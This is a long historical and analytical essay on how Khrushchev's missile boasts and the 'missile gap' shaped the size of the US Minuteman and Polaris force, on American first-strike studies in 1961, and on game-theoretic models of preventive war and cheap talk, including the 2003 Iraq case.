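| Eisenhower's last goals, January 1961 | 540 | 19 (304) | 50–200 forecast for mid-1961 |
| Already ordered or committed by autumn 1961 | 600 | 29 (464) | 50–100 in the June estimate |
| McNamara's plan for mid-1967, September 1961 | 1,000 | 41 (656) | 10–25 in the September estimate |
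| The services' requests for mid-1967, September 1961 | 2,600 | 45 (720) | 10–25 in the September estimate |
| The force in 1967 | 1,000 | 41 (656) | 310–364 in 1966 |

The final force had 812 more of these missiles than Eisenhower's last goals called for. Decisions in Kennedy's first months added about 220 of them, and decisions in the autumn of 1961 or later added the other 592.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two presidents. Eisenhower's Minuteman goal was for mid-1964, and McNamara planned 600 for that date, only 60 more. Most of the growth came from continuing to buy missiles after mid-1964, and Eisenhower might well have ordered more for those years.

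The plan then stopped growing. In September 1961 McNamara had expected to have 1,100 Minutemen in silos by 1969, and in late 1963 officials were still discussing 1,200. Kermit Gordon, the budget director, told the new president, Lyndon Johnson, that the need for any beyond the 950 already approved was "questionable" (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*). The government settled on 1,000.

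### Ordering missiles after the gap had disappeared

The timing makes it harder to explain the buildup by the missile gap. McNamara recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he and Gilpatric needed only three or four weeks to find that the gap favored the United States. He put the American force at about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet force at about 300, most of them on bombers. Firm intelligence came later, in June and especially September 1961, but still before the largest commitments.

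But McNamara's September memorandum did not fully reflect the new intelligence. It put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers, about twice the agencies' new estimate, and projected 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964. Its target list came from a study finished in June, and McNamara had sent the services a version for comment on 29 August, when the old estimates were still in effect.

Although General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, wanted far more missiles than McNamara did, he complained in his *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* that the plan assumed a Soviet threat "of unrealistic dimensions". He objected that the plan's middle estimate of enemy missiles looked like a simple average of two extreme views, both from estimates already under major revision.

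The number of Soviet missiles mattered to the plan because each missile site was a target. McNamara listed 1,350 to 2,200 aim points for 1967. About 800 of these were cities, bomber bases, air defences and other targets that did not depend on the number of Soviet missiles. Missile sites made up the rest, between two-fifths and two-thirds of the list. A planner who expected fewer Soviet missiles would have had a shorter list and a weaker case for a large force.

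The old estimates probably influenced the September plan. But officials had four months to correct the plan before the budget went to Congress in January, and several tried.

*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* collected the views of Kennedy's senior advisers and the Budget Bureau. The advisers included Dean Rusk, McGeorge Bundy and General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative. Most of them thought the proposed forces "exceed requirements that can be justified on purely military grounds". They said McNamara's own analysis suggested that a smaller force would be enough, especially given the newer intelligence. They asked whether the United States needed 41 submarines threatening 200 Soviet cities when the 29 already committed could threaten about 150.

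McNamara compared his planned force with the much larger forces the services wanted, assuming in each case that the Soviet Union struck first. He calculated that in 1967 either force would destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities on middle assumptions, and 68 per cent if nearly everything went wrong. The services' extra missiles would not increase that damage, but they would help against military targets, raising the share of protected Soviet ICBM sites destroyed from 7 to 25 per cent on middle assumptions. McNamara used these figures to show that the services wanted too much, but he did not test whether a force smaller than his own would be enough.

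Carl Kaysen, Bundy's deputy, and the Budget Bureau argued for some cuts in the missile programme that autumn and lost. McNamara later recalled, though he was unsure of the figure, that Kaysen thought about 400 Minutemen would be enough, and added, "He may well have been right." *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, written two years later, in 1963, reports that Kaysen still had doubts and thought 950 Minutemen could do almost the same job as 1,200, though he did not press for a cut.

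### The Air Force, Congress and Berlin

The Soviet force was small, but the Air Force had several other reasons for wanting a large American one. McNamara told WGBH that he and Kennedy visited Vandenberg, an Air Force missile base in California, in 1962, and that the general in charge of Strategic Air Command began a sentence there with "when we get the 10,000 Minutemen". Kennedy stopped him and asked McNamara whether they were ordering 10,000. McNamara said they were ordering 1,000. The Air Force chief of staff had already cut the general's figure to 3,000.

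No intelligence estimate showed a need for 10,000 Minutemen. LeMay's memorandum suggests why the Air Force kept asking for more missiles after the Soviet threat had shrunk. He wanted the United States to be able to strike first if it had clear warning of a Soviet attack. A small, exposed Soviet force would be much easier to destroy than a large one, so evidence of Soviet weakness could justify a bigger American force as well as fear of Soviet strength had. The Joint Chiefs denied in November 1962 that they or the Air Force recommended a full first-strike capability, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. But the Air Force still wanted to hit Soviet missiles before they were launched, and that goal set no obvious limit on how many missiles to buy.

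The services also expected to bargain. Major William Smith, an aide to Taylor, wrote in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 2* that their opening requests were "optimistically stated for negotiating purposes". He suspected that McNamara had set up a straw man by comparing his own plan only with those requests. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force had asked for 600 more Minutemen, but the Joint Chiefs had agreed on 300, and the Army and Navy would have accepted 100, the number McNamara chose. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels*, a detailed history of the programme, attributes the final totals largely to political and bureaucratic bargaining. The total of 1,000 fits that view, since it lies between Kaysen's 400 and the Air Force's 3,000, and no surviving calculation produces exactly that number.

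Congress and the public sided with the Air Force. LeMay was convinced that both would support a bigger budget. McNamara recalled constant pressure from Congress to buy more strategic weapons. The November paper warned Kennedy that even McNamara's plan would require a major effort to change a widespread belief that safety depended on ever more missiles.

The missile gap could go on affecting the size of the force after officials had stopped believing in it, because Democrats, Kennedy among them, had told voters for three years that the country was falling behind. If Kennedy had then announced that 400 Minutemen were enough, he would have had to explain why he had been so alarmed. This is the best reply to the objection about timing, since correcting a secret estimate in September did not change what the public believed. But Kennedy had done much more than Khrushchev to persuade American voters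 that the gap existed.

The Berlin crisis explains less about the size of the missile force than its timing suggests. It peaked between June and October 1961, while McNamara was writing his plan, and it made any cut in defence look weak. But the November paper linked the crisis to soldiers rather than missiles. The Army had temporarily added 152,000 men because of Berlin, and the argument was over how many to keep. Missiles ordered in the 1963 budget would arrive far too late to help in Berlin, and McNamara was planning to order them more slowly.

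Momentum in missile production had some effect, but less than one might expect. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7* (1961) that he wanted to keep the Minuteman production base so that the force could expand quickly. LeMay warned that delaying a decision on more missiles would disrupt an orderly programme. By then McNamara was expanding capacity to over 60 missiles a month, or more than 700 a year. Yet he asked for only 150 Minutemen in the 1963 budget, including the 50 for railway cars. If production capacity had determined the request, he would have asked for far more.

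### "Take that requirement and double it"

McNamara explained the size of the force as insurance. On 5 December 1962 he told Kennedy that estimates of what the country needed were very uncertain. He advised Kennedy to "take that requirement and double it and buy it", according to the transcript quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). He thought this was worth the money because the country could not risk having too few missiles.

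This was just over six weeks after Kennedy had announced the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and more than a year after the end of the missile gap. McNamara knew roughly how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had, but he was insuring against the number it might have several years later. He told WGBH that missiles took five to seven years to design, produce and deploy, so he had to estimate how many the Soviet Union could build in that time. He planned for what he called "the most probable worst case", and suspected that Kaysen had planned for the most probable case.

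Extra missiles were fairly cheap insurance. According to McNamara's 1961 memorandum, a Minuteman cost $5.5 million over five years, and 250 of them cost as much as one wing of B-52 bombers with its tankers and air-launched missiles. At that price, a cautious official could buy a few hundred extra missiles without giving up much else.

But the same memorandum undermines the argument for buying so many missiles so early. McNamara wrote that if the Soviet Union built more than expected, the United States would find out in time to expand its own force. Once the new factory capacity was ready, a Minuteman would take about 26 months from order to deployment. He was therefore paying for two safeguards against the same risk, the capacity to build missiles quickly and the missiles themselves. The Minuteman had already been designed, so it did not need the five to seven years he gave WGBH, which may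 be right for designing a new missile.

McNamara also set a high standard for deterrence. He admitted to WGBH that he was certain Soviet leaders would have considered much less damage unacceptable than his planners assumed, and that the country had bought "a much larger force than we needed for deterrence". In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967), he said that 400 warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. Khrushchev had thought one explosion in an American city would be too many for Eisenhower. McNamara and Khrushchev applied very different standards, and an accurate count of Soviet missiles would not have removed that difference.

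Kennedy seems to have had more doubts than McNamara about the size of the missile force. At a meeting in September 1963, he worried about "overkill", building far more weapons than anyone could use, while McNamara appeared to want a somewhat larger force.

By 1967 McNamara had become a critic of the arms race he had helped to run. That June he spoke of the "insane road" both countries were following (National Security Archive, 2021). In his September speech in San Francisco, he said that a buildup on either side necessarily triggered a reaction on the other, and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuelled the arms race.

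In the same speech McNamara conceded that the United States could have built a smaller arsenal with more accurate information about planned Soviet forces. He said that the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs when he took office in 1961, and that he had no evidence it meant to use its full capacity to build more. He had insured against that possibility because he could not rule it out. He was therefore not saying that the missile gap caused the buildup, though his concession is often read that way.

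Khrushchev's boasts had inflated American estimates of the missiles he already had or was about to have, and satellites corrected those estimates in 1961. Satellites could not show his plans for 1967, which would have been just as hidden if he had never boasted. To reduce McNamara's uncertainty about those plans, Khrushchev would have had to disclose them in a way the Americans could check, and he would probably also have had to limit his future building.

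Speaking in Nashville in March 1967, President Johnson said that satellite photographs had shown American guesses about enemy missiles to be far off, and that the country had been building things it did not need. He was right about the guesses, but the government ordered about 600 of the 1,656 Minuteman and Polaris missiles after the satellites had exposed the error, so bad intelligence about existing Soviet forces can't fully explain the buildup.

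### Wohlstetter's objection

Albert Wohlstetter, whose warnings about vulnerable bombers had helped shape the 1950s debate, rejected the action-reaction account altogether, calling it a "portentous tautology" in a 1974 essay in *Foreign Policy*. He argued that American forces had not followed estimates of Soviet ones. For most of the 1960s the estimates had been too low, and American spending on strategic weapons had fallen while the Soviet force grew.

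Government records support him on both points. Smith's 1963 memorandum shows the budget for strategic offensive forces falling by about two-fifths, from $9.11 billion in 1962 to a planned $5.33 billion in 1965. Late in 1966, an analysis for the secretary of state (Kitchen 1966) reported that the Soviet missile force was growing faster than expected. The Pentagon now thought the Soviets might have 660 to 1,000 land-based missiles by 1971; a year earlier it had forecast 500 to 800 for 1970. Yet McNamara planned to hold the American force at 1,054 ICBMs, including 54 of the larger Titans, and 656 submarine missiles through 1972. If American numbers had simply followed estimates of Soviet ones, they should have risen at this point.

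The main weakness of Wohlstetter's case is that launchers and dollars are incomplete measures. The plan Kitchen described kept the same number of missiles but gave many of them several warheads, each able to hit a different target. The missile force would grow from about 1,400 warheads in 1966 to over 4,000 by 1972. Kitchen explained that uncertainty about Soviet missile defences and future Soviet warheads had caused the Americans "to hedge heavily". They were still reacting to what they feared the Soviet Union might build, but by adding warheads rather than launchers.

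Paul Warnke, later President Carter's chief arms negotiator, answered Wohlstetter in an essay called "Apes on a Treadmill". He argued that buying unnecessary weapons to gain bargaining strength would only bring a comparable Soviet response. Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, doubted that restraint would work any better. He said that the Soviets built up when the Americans did, and that "when we slow down, the Soviets build up". Brown's remark fits the later 1960s better than Warnke's argument does, because the Soviet force kept growing after the American missile count levelled off.

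Wohlstetter showed that American forces did not rise and fall with each new estimate, but this does not settle what happened in 1961. A government can choose a number of missiles when it is frightened and keep that number after the fear has passed. Most of the estimates he criticised also came after the missile gap, when the agencies had begun to underestimate Soviet forces. His work is strong evidence against a continuous race in which each side matched the other, but only weak evidence against the claim that an earlier scare helped to set the American total.

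### How many missiles the bluff could explain

By the doubters' figures, at most about half of the American missile force was open to serious dispute. If the United States had bought the 400 Minutemen that McNamara remembered Kaysen suggesting, and stopped at 29 Polaris submarines, it would have had 864 missiles, 792 fewer than it actually did. The actual force exceeded Eisenhower's last goals by 812 missiles. Many people with no interest in Khrushchev's speeches wanted those extra missiles.

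Fear of the missile gap, including its lingering effect on Congress, might account for a quarter to a half of those 800 or so missiles, or 200 to 400. The rest would come from the Air Force's ambitions, McNamara's desire for insurance and the high standard he set for deterrence. Khrushchev's boasts were only one cause of the fear, along with real missile tests, Soviet secrecy and American assumptions. If the boasts caused a quarter to a half of the fear, they added 50 to 200 missiles, or 3 to 12 per cent of the final force.

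These fractions are judgments, and others could reasonably choose different ones from the same documents. Blaming the boasts for the whole fear would give 400 missiles, about a quarter of the force. A much higher figure is hard to defend because it would require assuming that the Air Force's requests and McNamara's worst-case planning also depended on what Khrushchev said. Zero is possible but unlikely, because the September plan still used inflated estimates and Kennedy had promised voters more missiles.

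Even 200 fewer missiles would have left the United States with over 1,450, and the difference would have appeared mostly after 1964. That was too late to help Khrushchev in October 1961, when Gilpatric exposed his weakness, or in the Cuban missile crisis a year later. McNamara's decisions of early 1961 were more likely to hurt him in those years, because they affected when missiles arrived and McNamara made them while the size of the Soviet force was still in doubt. Moving up the schedule for five submarines put 80 missiles at sea ten months sooner. McNamara might have done that anyway to protect America's ability to retaliate, but the belief that Soviet missiles were coming off a production line gave him a reason to hurry.

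## Whether exaggerated strength invites a preventive attack

An opponent that fears a growing missile force can attack it instead of building more missiles of its own. For about four years Khrushchev boasted of a force that a handful of bombs could have destroyed if the Americans had known where to aim them. The United States never attacked, but several Americans thought about striking first.

Boasting about weapons can lead to war in three ways. An opponent that believes the claimed weapons are still being built may start a preventive war. An opponent that believes they are already deployed may mistake an exercise or a radar fault for the start of an attack and launch a pre-emptive strike. An opponent that has seen through the boast may attack because it knows how little the boaster can do in return.

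### Preventive war before the missile claims

Americans debated preventive war most seriously before Khrushchev had any missiles to boast about. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week if ordered to.

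The argument for preventive war returned after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. In a note to his secretary of state that September, Eisenhower wondered whether an endless and ruinously expensive arms race might oblige the United States to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed considering a deliberate war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. By then Eisenhower had decided against the idea. He asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, and told reporters in August that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war. In January 1955 he approved a policy paper that rejected it.

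Soviet deception can't have caused this debate, since even the bomber flyby in Moscow came six months after that paper. The fear behind the debate was also accurate, because the Soviet Union was going to acquire hydrogen bombs and the means to deliver them.

Khrushchev's missile claims did little to make top American officials reconsider a preventive attack. In its secret report of November 1957, the Gaither committee observed that the American position might never be so strong again, which could have been an argument for attacking soon. But the committee concluded that this could be the best time to negotiate.

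### LeMay's policy

Pre-emption had more support than preventive attack. In 1957 Robert Sprague, an industrialist who helped lead the Gaither committee, visited Strategic Air Command in Omaha and found that its bombers could not take off in time if radar gave the only warning. In Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Sprague recalls that General Curtis LeMay, who led the command until the middle of that year, was not worried, because American spy planes would show him Soviet bombers massing and he would destroy them before they took off. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his own.

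Sprague is the main witness, and he told the story decades later. In a recollection held by GBH, the Boston broadcaster, he describes warning Eisenhower privately that the bombers could not retaliate on radar warning alone, while the military chiefs stood along the wall and said nothing. He also says that within a week a third of the command's aircraft were in the air around the clock. According to the command's own history, the aircraft on alert were kept on the ground and did not make up a third of the force until 1960, so Sprague's memory for detail was poor.

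LeMay's papers also make him look more restrained. According to a Washington Times review (2019) of Trevor Albertson's book on him, *Winning Armageddon*, LeMay distinguished sharply between preventive and pre-emptive attack, and said a pre-emptive strike required "policy-level approval", meaning the president's. Another reviewer, Katz, complains that the book leaves unclear whether pre-emption was national policy or only LeMay's recommendation. By 1961 the national war plan certainly included an option for it.

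LeMay was watching for massed bombers, so Khrushchev's missile claims had little to do with his readiness to strike. But the claims could have made pre-emption more likely by making false alarms harder to dismiss. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961) examined the danger of a false alarm. Its author, Carl Kaysen, was the White House aide who argued that autumn for fewer missiles. Bombers that took off on an alarm and were then recalled might already have flown for six hours, and after landing they would need about eight more before they could leave again. The aircraft on alert were a third of the force and carried nearly half its weapons. Kaysen feared that once they were in the air, officials would refuse to accept that the alarm was false, because a recall would leave the United States so exposed. Officials would be more reluctant the more missiles they thought the Soviet Union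 had ready.

A false alarm came on 5 October 1960, when the new warning radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon and computers reported a missile attack. As the story is usually told, the deputy commander of North American air defence asked where Khrushchev was. He was at the United Nations in New York, and his presence there was better evidence of his intentions than anything he said during the visit, including his speech six days later comparing Soviet rocket production to sausage-making.

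### Fifty-five bombers

Kaysen's study of 5 September 1961, prompted by the Berlin crisis, is the closest documented link between the missile bluff and a first strike. If Soviet troops defeated an American force trying to reach Berlin, the only nuclear plan available would be SIOP-62 (Single Integrated Operational Plan), which would have hit China and eastern Europe as well as the Soviet Union. Kaysen quoted official estimates that the full attack would kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population. The National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives the total in its title. Kaysen asked whether the president would really be ready to order such an attack after Soviet troops had driven back three divisions.

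Kaysen proposed that the military study a much smaller attack, made without warning, on the forces that could reach the United States. It had 88 aim points: 46 bomber bases, 26 airfields where bombers would refuel on the way to America, and 16 points at missile sites. He thought there were at most eight ICBM sites and allowed two aim points for each, although the Americans could target only four of the sites. The refuelling airfields could be hit an hour later, which left 62 points for the first wave. Since 21 of the bombers could each hit two neighbouring targets, 41 bombers would be enough. Kaysen added 14 more in case a quarter failed to arrive. The bombers would cross the Soviet border in many places, flying low to stay under the radar, and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes.

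| | SIOP-62, full force | Kaysen's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Aim points | 1,077 | 88 |
| Aircraft and missiles | About 2,300 | 55 bombers in the first wave |
| Soviet deaths | 54 per cent of the population | 500,000 to 1 million from the first raid |
| American losses | At least 16 million casualties | From none to a national catastrophe; 5 to 13 million deaths if a few megatons hit cities |

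The idea was fragile because one or two surviving Soviet missiles, or a few bombers, could deliver the few megatons in the last figure. Kaysen admitted that his allowance for losses was arbitrary, that there could be more missile sites than he had counted, and that Soviet bombers might have dispersed or submarines might be at sea. Western Europe was even more exposed. He suggested that later waves could attack the medium-range missiles aimed at it, or that a threat to Soviet cities might keep Khrushchev from firing them. Either way, Western Europe's safety depended on Khrushchev staying calm while American bombs fell on his country.

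The discovery of Soviet weakness helped make the plan thinkable. Kaysen told WGBH in 1986 that an important reason for taking it seriously was that the Americans had by then identified only a very small number of working ICBM sites. If he had still believed there were 50 sites, they alone would have needed 100 aim points, more than his whole list. A raid that size would have needed many more aircraft, and he warned that a large attack would give the enemy time to launch. So the bluff gave the Soviet Union some protection while Americans believed it. But Khrushchev had also used his supposed strength to press demands over Berlin, and he was still pressing them when that protection ended.

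Few people in the government liked the idea. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, and Marcus Raskin, a White House aide, were sharply critical. Kaysen answered that he and Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official who worked on it with him, had wanted to see what such a plan would look like, not to carry it out. He granted that having a plan might make its use more likely, but thought an enormous attack might be more likely if the only plan was an enormous one. Twenty-five years later he was no longer sure the question had a sensible answer.

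Kennedy was interested enough in a first strike to ask about it. According to Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, General Taylor sent the Joint Chiefs a list of Kennedy's questions on 19 September. They covered whether a limited first strike was feasible and whether an attack could spare cities, China or eastern Europe. The next day Kennedy met General Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, who did not believe the new estimate of about 20 Soviet launch pads. Power recommended striking first if nuclear war became inevitable, once the Americans had found the key targets. Kennedy did not comment, but he asked how quickly the Soviets could launch.

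A week later General Lemnitzer told him that crews on routine standby would take up to three hours to fire and crews on full alert five to ten minutes. The R-7 took more than twice as long. The Americans had nearly corrected their estimate of the number of missiles, but they still thought the missiles could be fired much faster than they could, which made a first strike look riskier. On 11 October Lemnitzer defended the existing plan and implicitly rejected Kaysen's alternative.

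Minutes of a White House meeting on 10 October, later published by the State Department, show that the idea of striking first had at least one senior supporter. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, opposed limited nuclear options in defence of West Berlin, according to *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter of a book about him. The minutes show that he thought small nuclear strikes would tempt the Soviets to launch a big one, so the United States should seriously consider launching its own first. He believed the United States could in some sense win by doing so. McNamara replied that neither side could be sure of winning by striking first, and that both had every reason not to try.

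The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) uses notes of a National Security Council meeting on 20 July 1961 as evidence of a more deliberate plan. Participants discussed a surprise attack in late 1963, but it is unclear from the notes whose attack it was, and the group presenting the study examined a possible nuclear war every year. Kennedy asked what an American strike in the winter of 1962 would achieve, and Allen Dulles said that the United States would have too few missiles by then. This is good evidence of curiosity about a first strike, but not of an intention to launch one.

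Schwarz's *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (2013) argues that Soviet leaders suspected that Washington found a first strike attractive. After Gilpatric's speech, they also realized that the Americans knew how weak Soviet forces were, which gave them a reason to risk putting missiles in Cuba.

### When hidden arming is worth a war

A model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) helps explain why the Americans held back, even though they expected Soviet power to grow and knew by late 1961 that they were ahead. Earlier theories of preventive war usually treated a shift in power as something that happens to states, like faster economic growth. In this model, a weaker state chooses whether to arm, and because weapons take time to build, a stronger state can attack before they are ready. The stronger state will want to attack if the harm the weapons would do to its position, multiplied by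 the chance that they are coming, exceeds the harm it would suffer in a war.

If the stronger state can see a rival's decision to arm, there is no war, because a rival that knows arming would bring on an attack does not arm. War becomes possible when the rival can arm in secret and present the finished weapons as an accomplished fact.

Suppose that a rival's new weapons would force the stronger country into concessions worth $40 billion, and that a war to prevent this would cost it $15 billion. The stronger country gains from attacking if the chance that the rival is arming is above 15/40, or 37.5 per cent. The rival would gain the same $40 billion from weapons that cost $20 billion to build. If the stronger country never attacked, the rival would always arm. But the rival would not waste money on arming if it was sure to be attacked, and the attacks would then be pointless. If the stronger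 country has no evidence either way, then in equilibrium the rival arms 37.5 per cent of the time and the stronger country attacks half the time. As a result, 62.5 per cent of its attacks are against a country that was not arming.

Making war cheaper makes this worse. When war costs $10 billion, the rival risks arming only a quarter of the time, and three wars in four are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro also find that states with an effective way to wage preventive war are more likely to attack a rival that is not arming.

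Suppose the stronger country in the example thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is arming, and so stays at peace. Then the rival boasts that its factories are turning out missiles. If countries that are arming are twice as likely to say this as countries that are not, the chance rises to 46 per cent, which is enough for war. But if the rival boasts of finished missiles instead, and the stronger country believes it and concludes that war would now cost $50 billion, it will not attack even if it is certain that more missiles are coming.

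Khrushchev made both kinds of claim, but neither mattered as much as it does in the example. Washington was already sure that the Soviet Union would build ICBMs sooner or later, so announcing mass production could not make it much more certain. And war would have been prohibitively destructive with or without the boasts. Kaysen's study put the Soviet bomber force at about 70 heavy bombers and 400 medium ones, which carried about three-quarters of the country's deliverable explosive power. Halpern judged in 1964 that Khrushchev might well find his forces adequate to deter a general war, even though they were still markedly inferior.

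Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a different model, in which states must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and they go to war less often than older models predict. American analysts made a similar kind of estimate when they counted Soviet test flights and pushed back the date by which they expected a large Soviet missile force. A state that expects better evidence next year has a reason to delay an attack until then.

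### Iraq

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The main public reason for the war was the belief that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq, if left alone, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. It concluded that Saddam had wanted to escape United Nations sanctions while keeping the ability to restart his weapons programmes. His main worry was Iran. He had fought a war against it from 1980 to 1988 and thought chemical weapons had helped save him. So he tried to satisfy the inspectors enough to end the sanctions while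 leaving Iran unsure whether he had disarmed.

The group found no written plan for reviving the weapons, and much of its account of Saddam's motives comes from interviews with him and his officials, who were prisoners with reasons to shape their stories. But Saddam told an FBI interviewer much the same thing in 2004, saying he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about what the United States would do if he kept the inspectors out. His own generals seem to have believed Iraq had the weapons, since the Survey Group reported that they were surprised when he told them, about three months before the invasion, that it had none.

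The case fits the model well in some respects. Arming was easy to hide, the evidence was ambiguous, and Washington expected a cheap war. The White House budget director estimated $50 billion to $60 billion, a small fraction of the eventual cost. Iraq had also hidden so much in the early 1990s that honest behaviour looked like concealment. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, read the Security Council an intercepted Iraqi order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions, as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. American researchers later studied captured Iraqi records and concluded that the order was part of an effort to comply with the inspections.

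Iraq is an imperfect example of exaggerated strength because Saddam was not boasting. Iraq denied having the weapons, and repeated the denial in a declaration of some 12,000 pages in December 2002. Unlike Khrushchev, who told the world that he had missiles, Saddam at most left a doubt in place, and in the last months before the invasion he was letting inspectors in. Iraq therefore shows the danger of being unable to prove weakness more clearly than the danger of exaggerating strength, though his earlier wish to keep Iran guessing is one reason so few people believed his denials.

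Washington had other motives too. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and the attacks of September 2001 had made the administration much less willing to live with risks. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the reason for war because it was the one reason everyone could agree on. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. If uncertainty about the weapons had been the only cause of the war, that report would have been a strong reason to give the inspectors more time, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

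The model therefore explains why doubt about Iraq's weapons could be enough to cause a war better than it explains the war's timing. It still accounts for much of the difference between Saddam's fate and Khrushchev's, because Iraq had nothing that could reach an American city, while the Soviet Union had bombers and, from 1960, a few real missiles.

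## When exaggeration deters and when it provokes

A country would like its rivals to believe it has hundreds of ICBMs, whether it has hundreds or none. If it would make the same claim in either case, a sensible listener should learn nothing from it. Yet Khrushchev's claims had some effect on American beliefs. An American who believed the Soviet force was large had less reason to attack the Soviet Union but more reason to build up American forces.

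### Why boasts should not work

Claims like these are cheap talk, meaning that a weak speaker can make them as easily as a strong one. The standard analysis is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, a sender with private information sends a message to a listener, who then does something that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the ranges can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer.

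Suppose a country has between 0 and 100 missiles, with every number equally likely, and wants its rival to believe it has ten more than it does. The rival wouldn't believe an exact figure, because it would expect the country to add ten. But it would believe "fewer than 30" or "more than 30", and would guess 15 after the first message and 65 after the second. A country with 20 missiles would like the rival to guess 30, and 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, so it truthfully says "fewer than 30". If the country wanted the rival to guess 25 too many, no division into ranges would be credible, and the rival should ignore whatever it said. Khrushchev had no ICBMs in service in 1958 and wanted the Americans to believe he had enough to destroy them, so they should have ignored his claims.

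According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, talk conveys no more information than babbling when one side's gain is always the other's loss. When the two sides want the same thing, the speaker can tell the whole truth and the listener can believe it. The Cold War fell between these cases because both governments wanted to avoid a nuclear war but disagreed about almost everything else.

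In his 1995 political science article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon applied similar reasoning to states. When one state is deciding how much to seize from another, and would seize less if it expected the other to fight hard, the threatened state will say whatever leads to the smallest seizure, whether or not it is true. The first state knows this, so it demands the same amount whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as if the threatened state had said nothing.

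Governments that expect bluster can also dismiss sincere warnings. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, and Russia went to war. But the German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin.

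A costly signal can solve the problem if a weaker state would be unwilling to send it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, objects that leaders have often credibly revealed their strength without costly signals. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, showed the Russian ambassador a copy of his secret treaty with Austria.

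If Lindsey is right, a strong Soviet Union could have proved its strength by showing one American general a field of missiles, and the Americans should have been suspicious when it never offered to. But a strong Soviet Union would also have had a good reason to keep its missiles hidden, because anyone who knew where the launch pads were could destroy them. A real force of R-7s would therefore have needed almost as much secrecy as an imaginary one.

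### Why the Americans listened

Most theories of communication assume either that the listener can check everything or that the speaker can lie without penalty. The economist Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats these as two ends of a continuum, and Soviet claims fell at different points along it. The Americans tracked Soviet missile tests, so falsely announcing one would have damaged Moscow's credibility, but they could not see inside the factories to check claims about production. Fearon allows that talk can be credible between states that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation, and Moscow's announcements of tests had been true.

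The next table uses invented numbers to show how one true and checkable fact can support a claim that nobody can check.

| Evidence so far | Chance that the Soviet Union has a large missile force |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A successful missile test | 50% |
| A boast of mass production | 56% |
| Photographs that find nothing, with a nine in ten chance of missing the force | 53% |
| Photographs that find nothing, with a one in a hundred chance of missing it | 1% |

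The last two rows are alternatives. The test has a large effect because every country with a large missile force must test its missiles, while in this example only a quarter of the others do. The boast adds just six points because four-fifths of the countries without a large force would make it too, and it would add nothing if all of them would. Secrecy matters more than the boast because it determines whether a search that finds nothing barely weakens the belief or destroys it. The American estimates followed roughly this pattern. They rested mainly on the R-7 tests and collapsed when satellites covered the places the U-2 had missed.

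### Looking weak and looking dangerous

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two opposite accounts of what a show of strength does. The deterrence model holds that looking weak is dangerous, because an aggressor will keep pushing if it thinks the countries defending the existing order lack strength or resolve. Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis* gives this as the central argument of deterrence theory. In the spiral model, the danger is looking threatening. A state that only wants to be safe buys weapons, and its neighbour, which cannot see its intentions, assumes the worst and buys weapons too. The first state takes this as proof of hostility and buys more.

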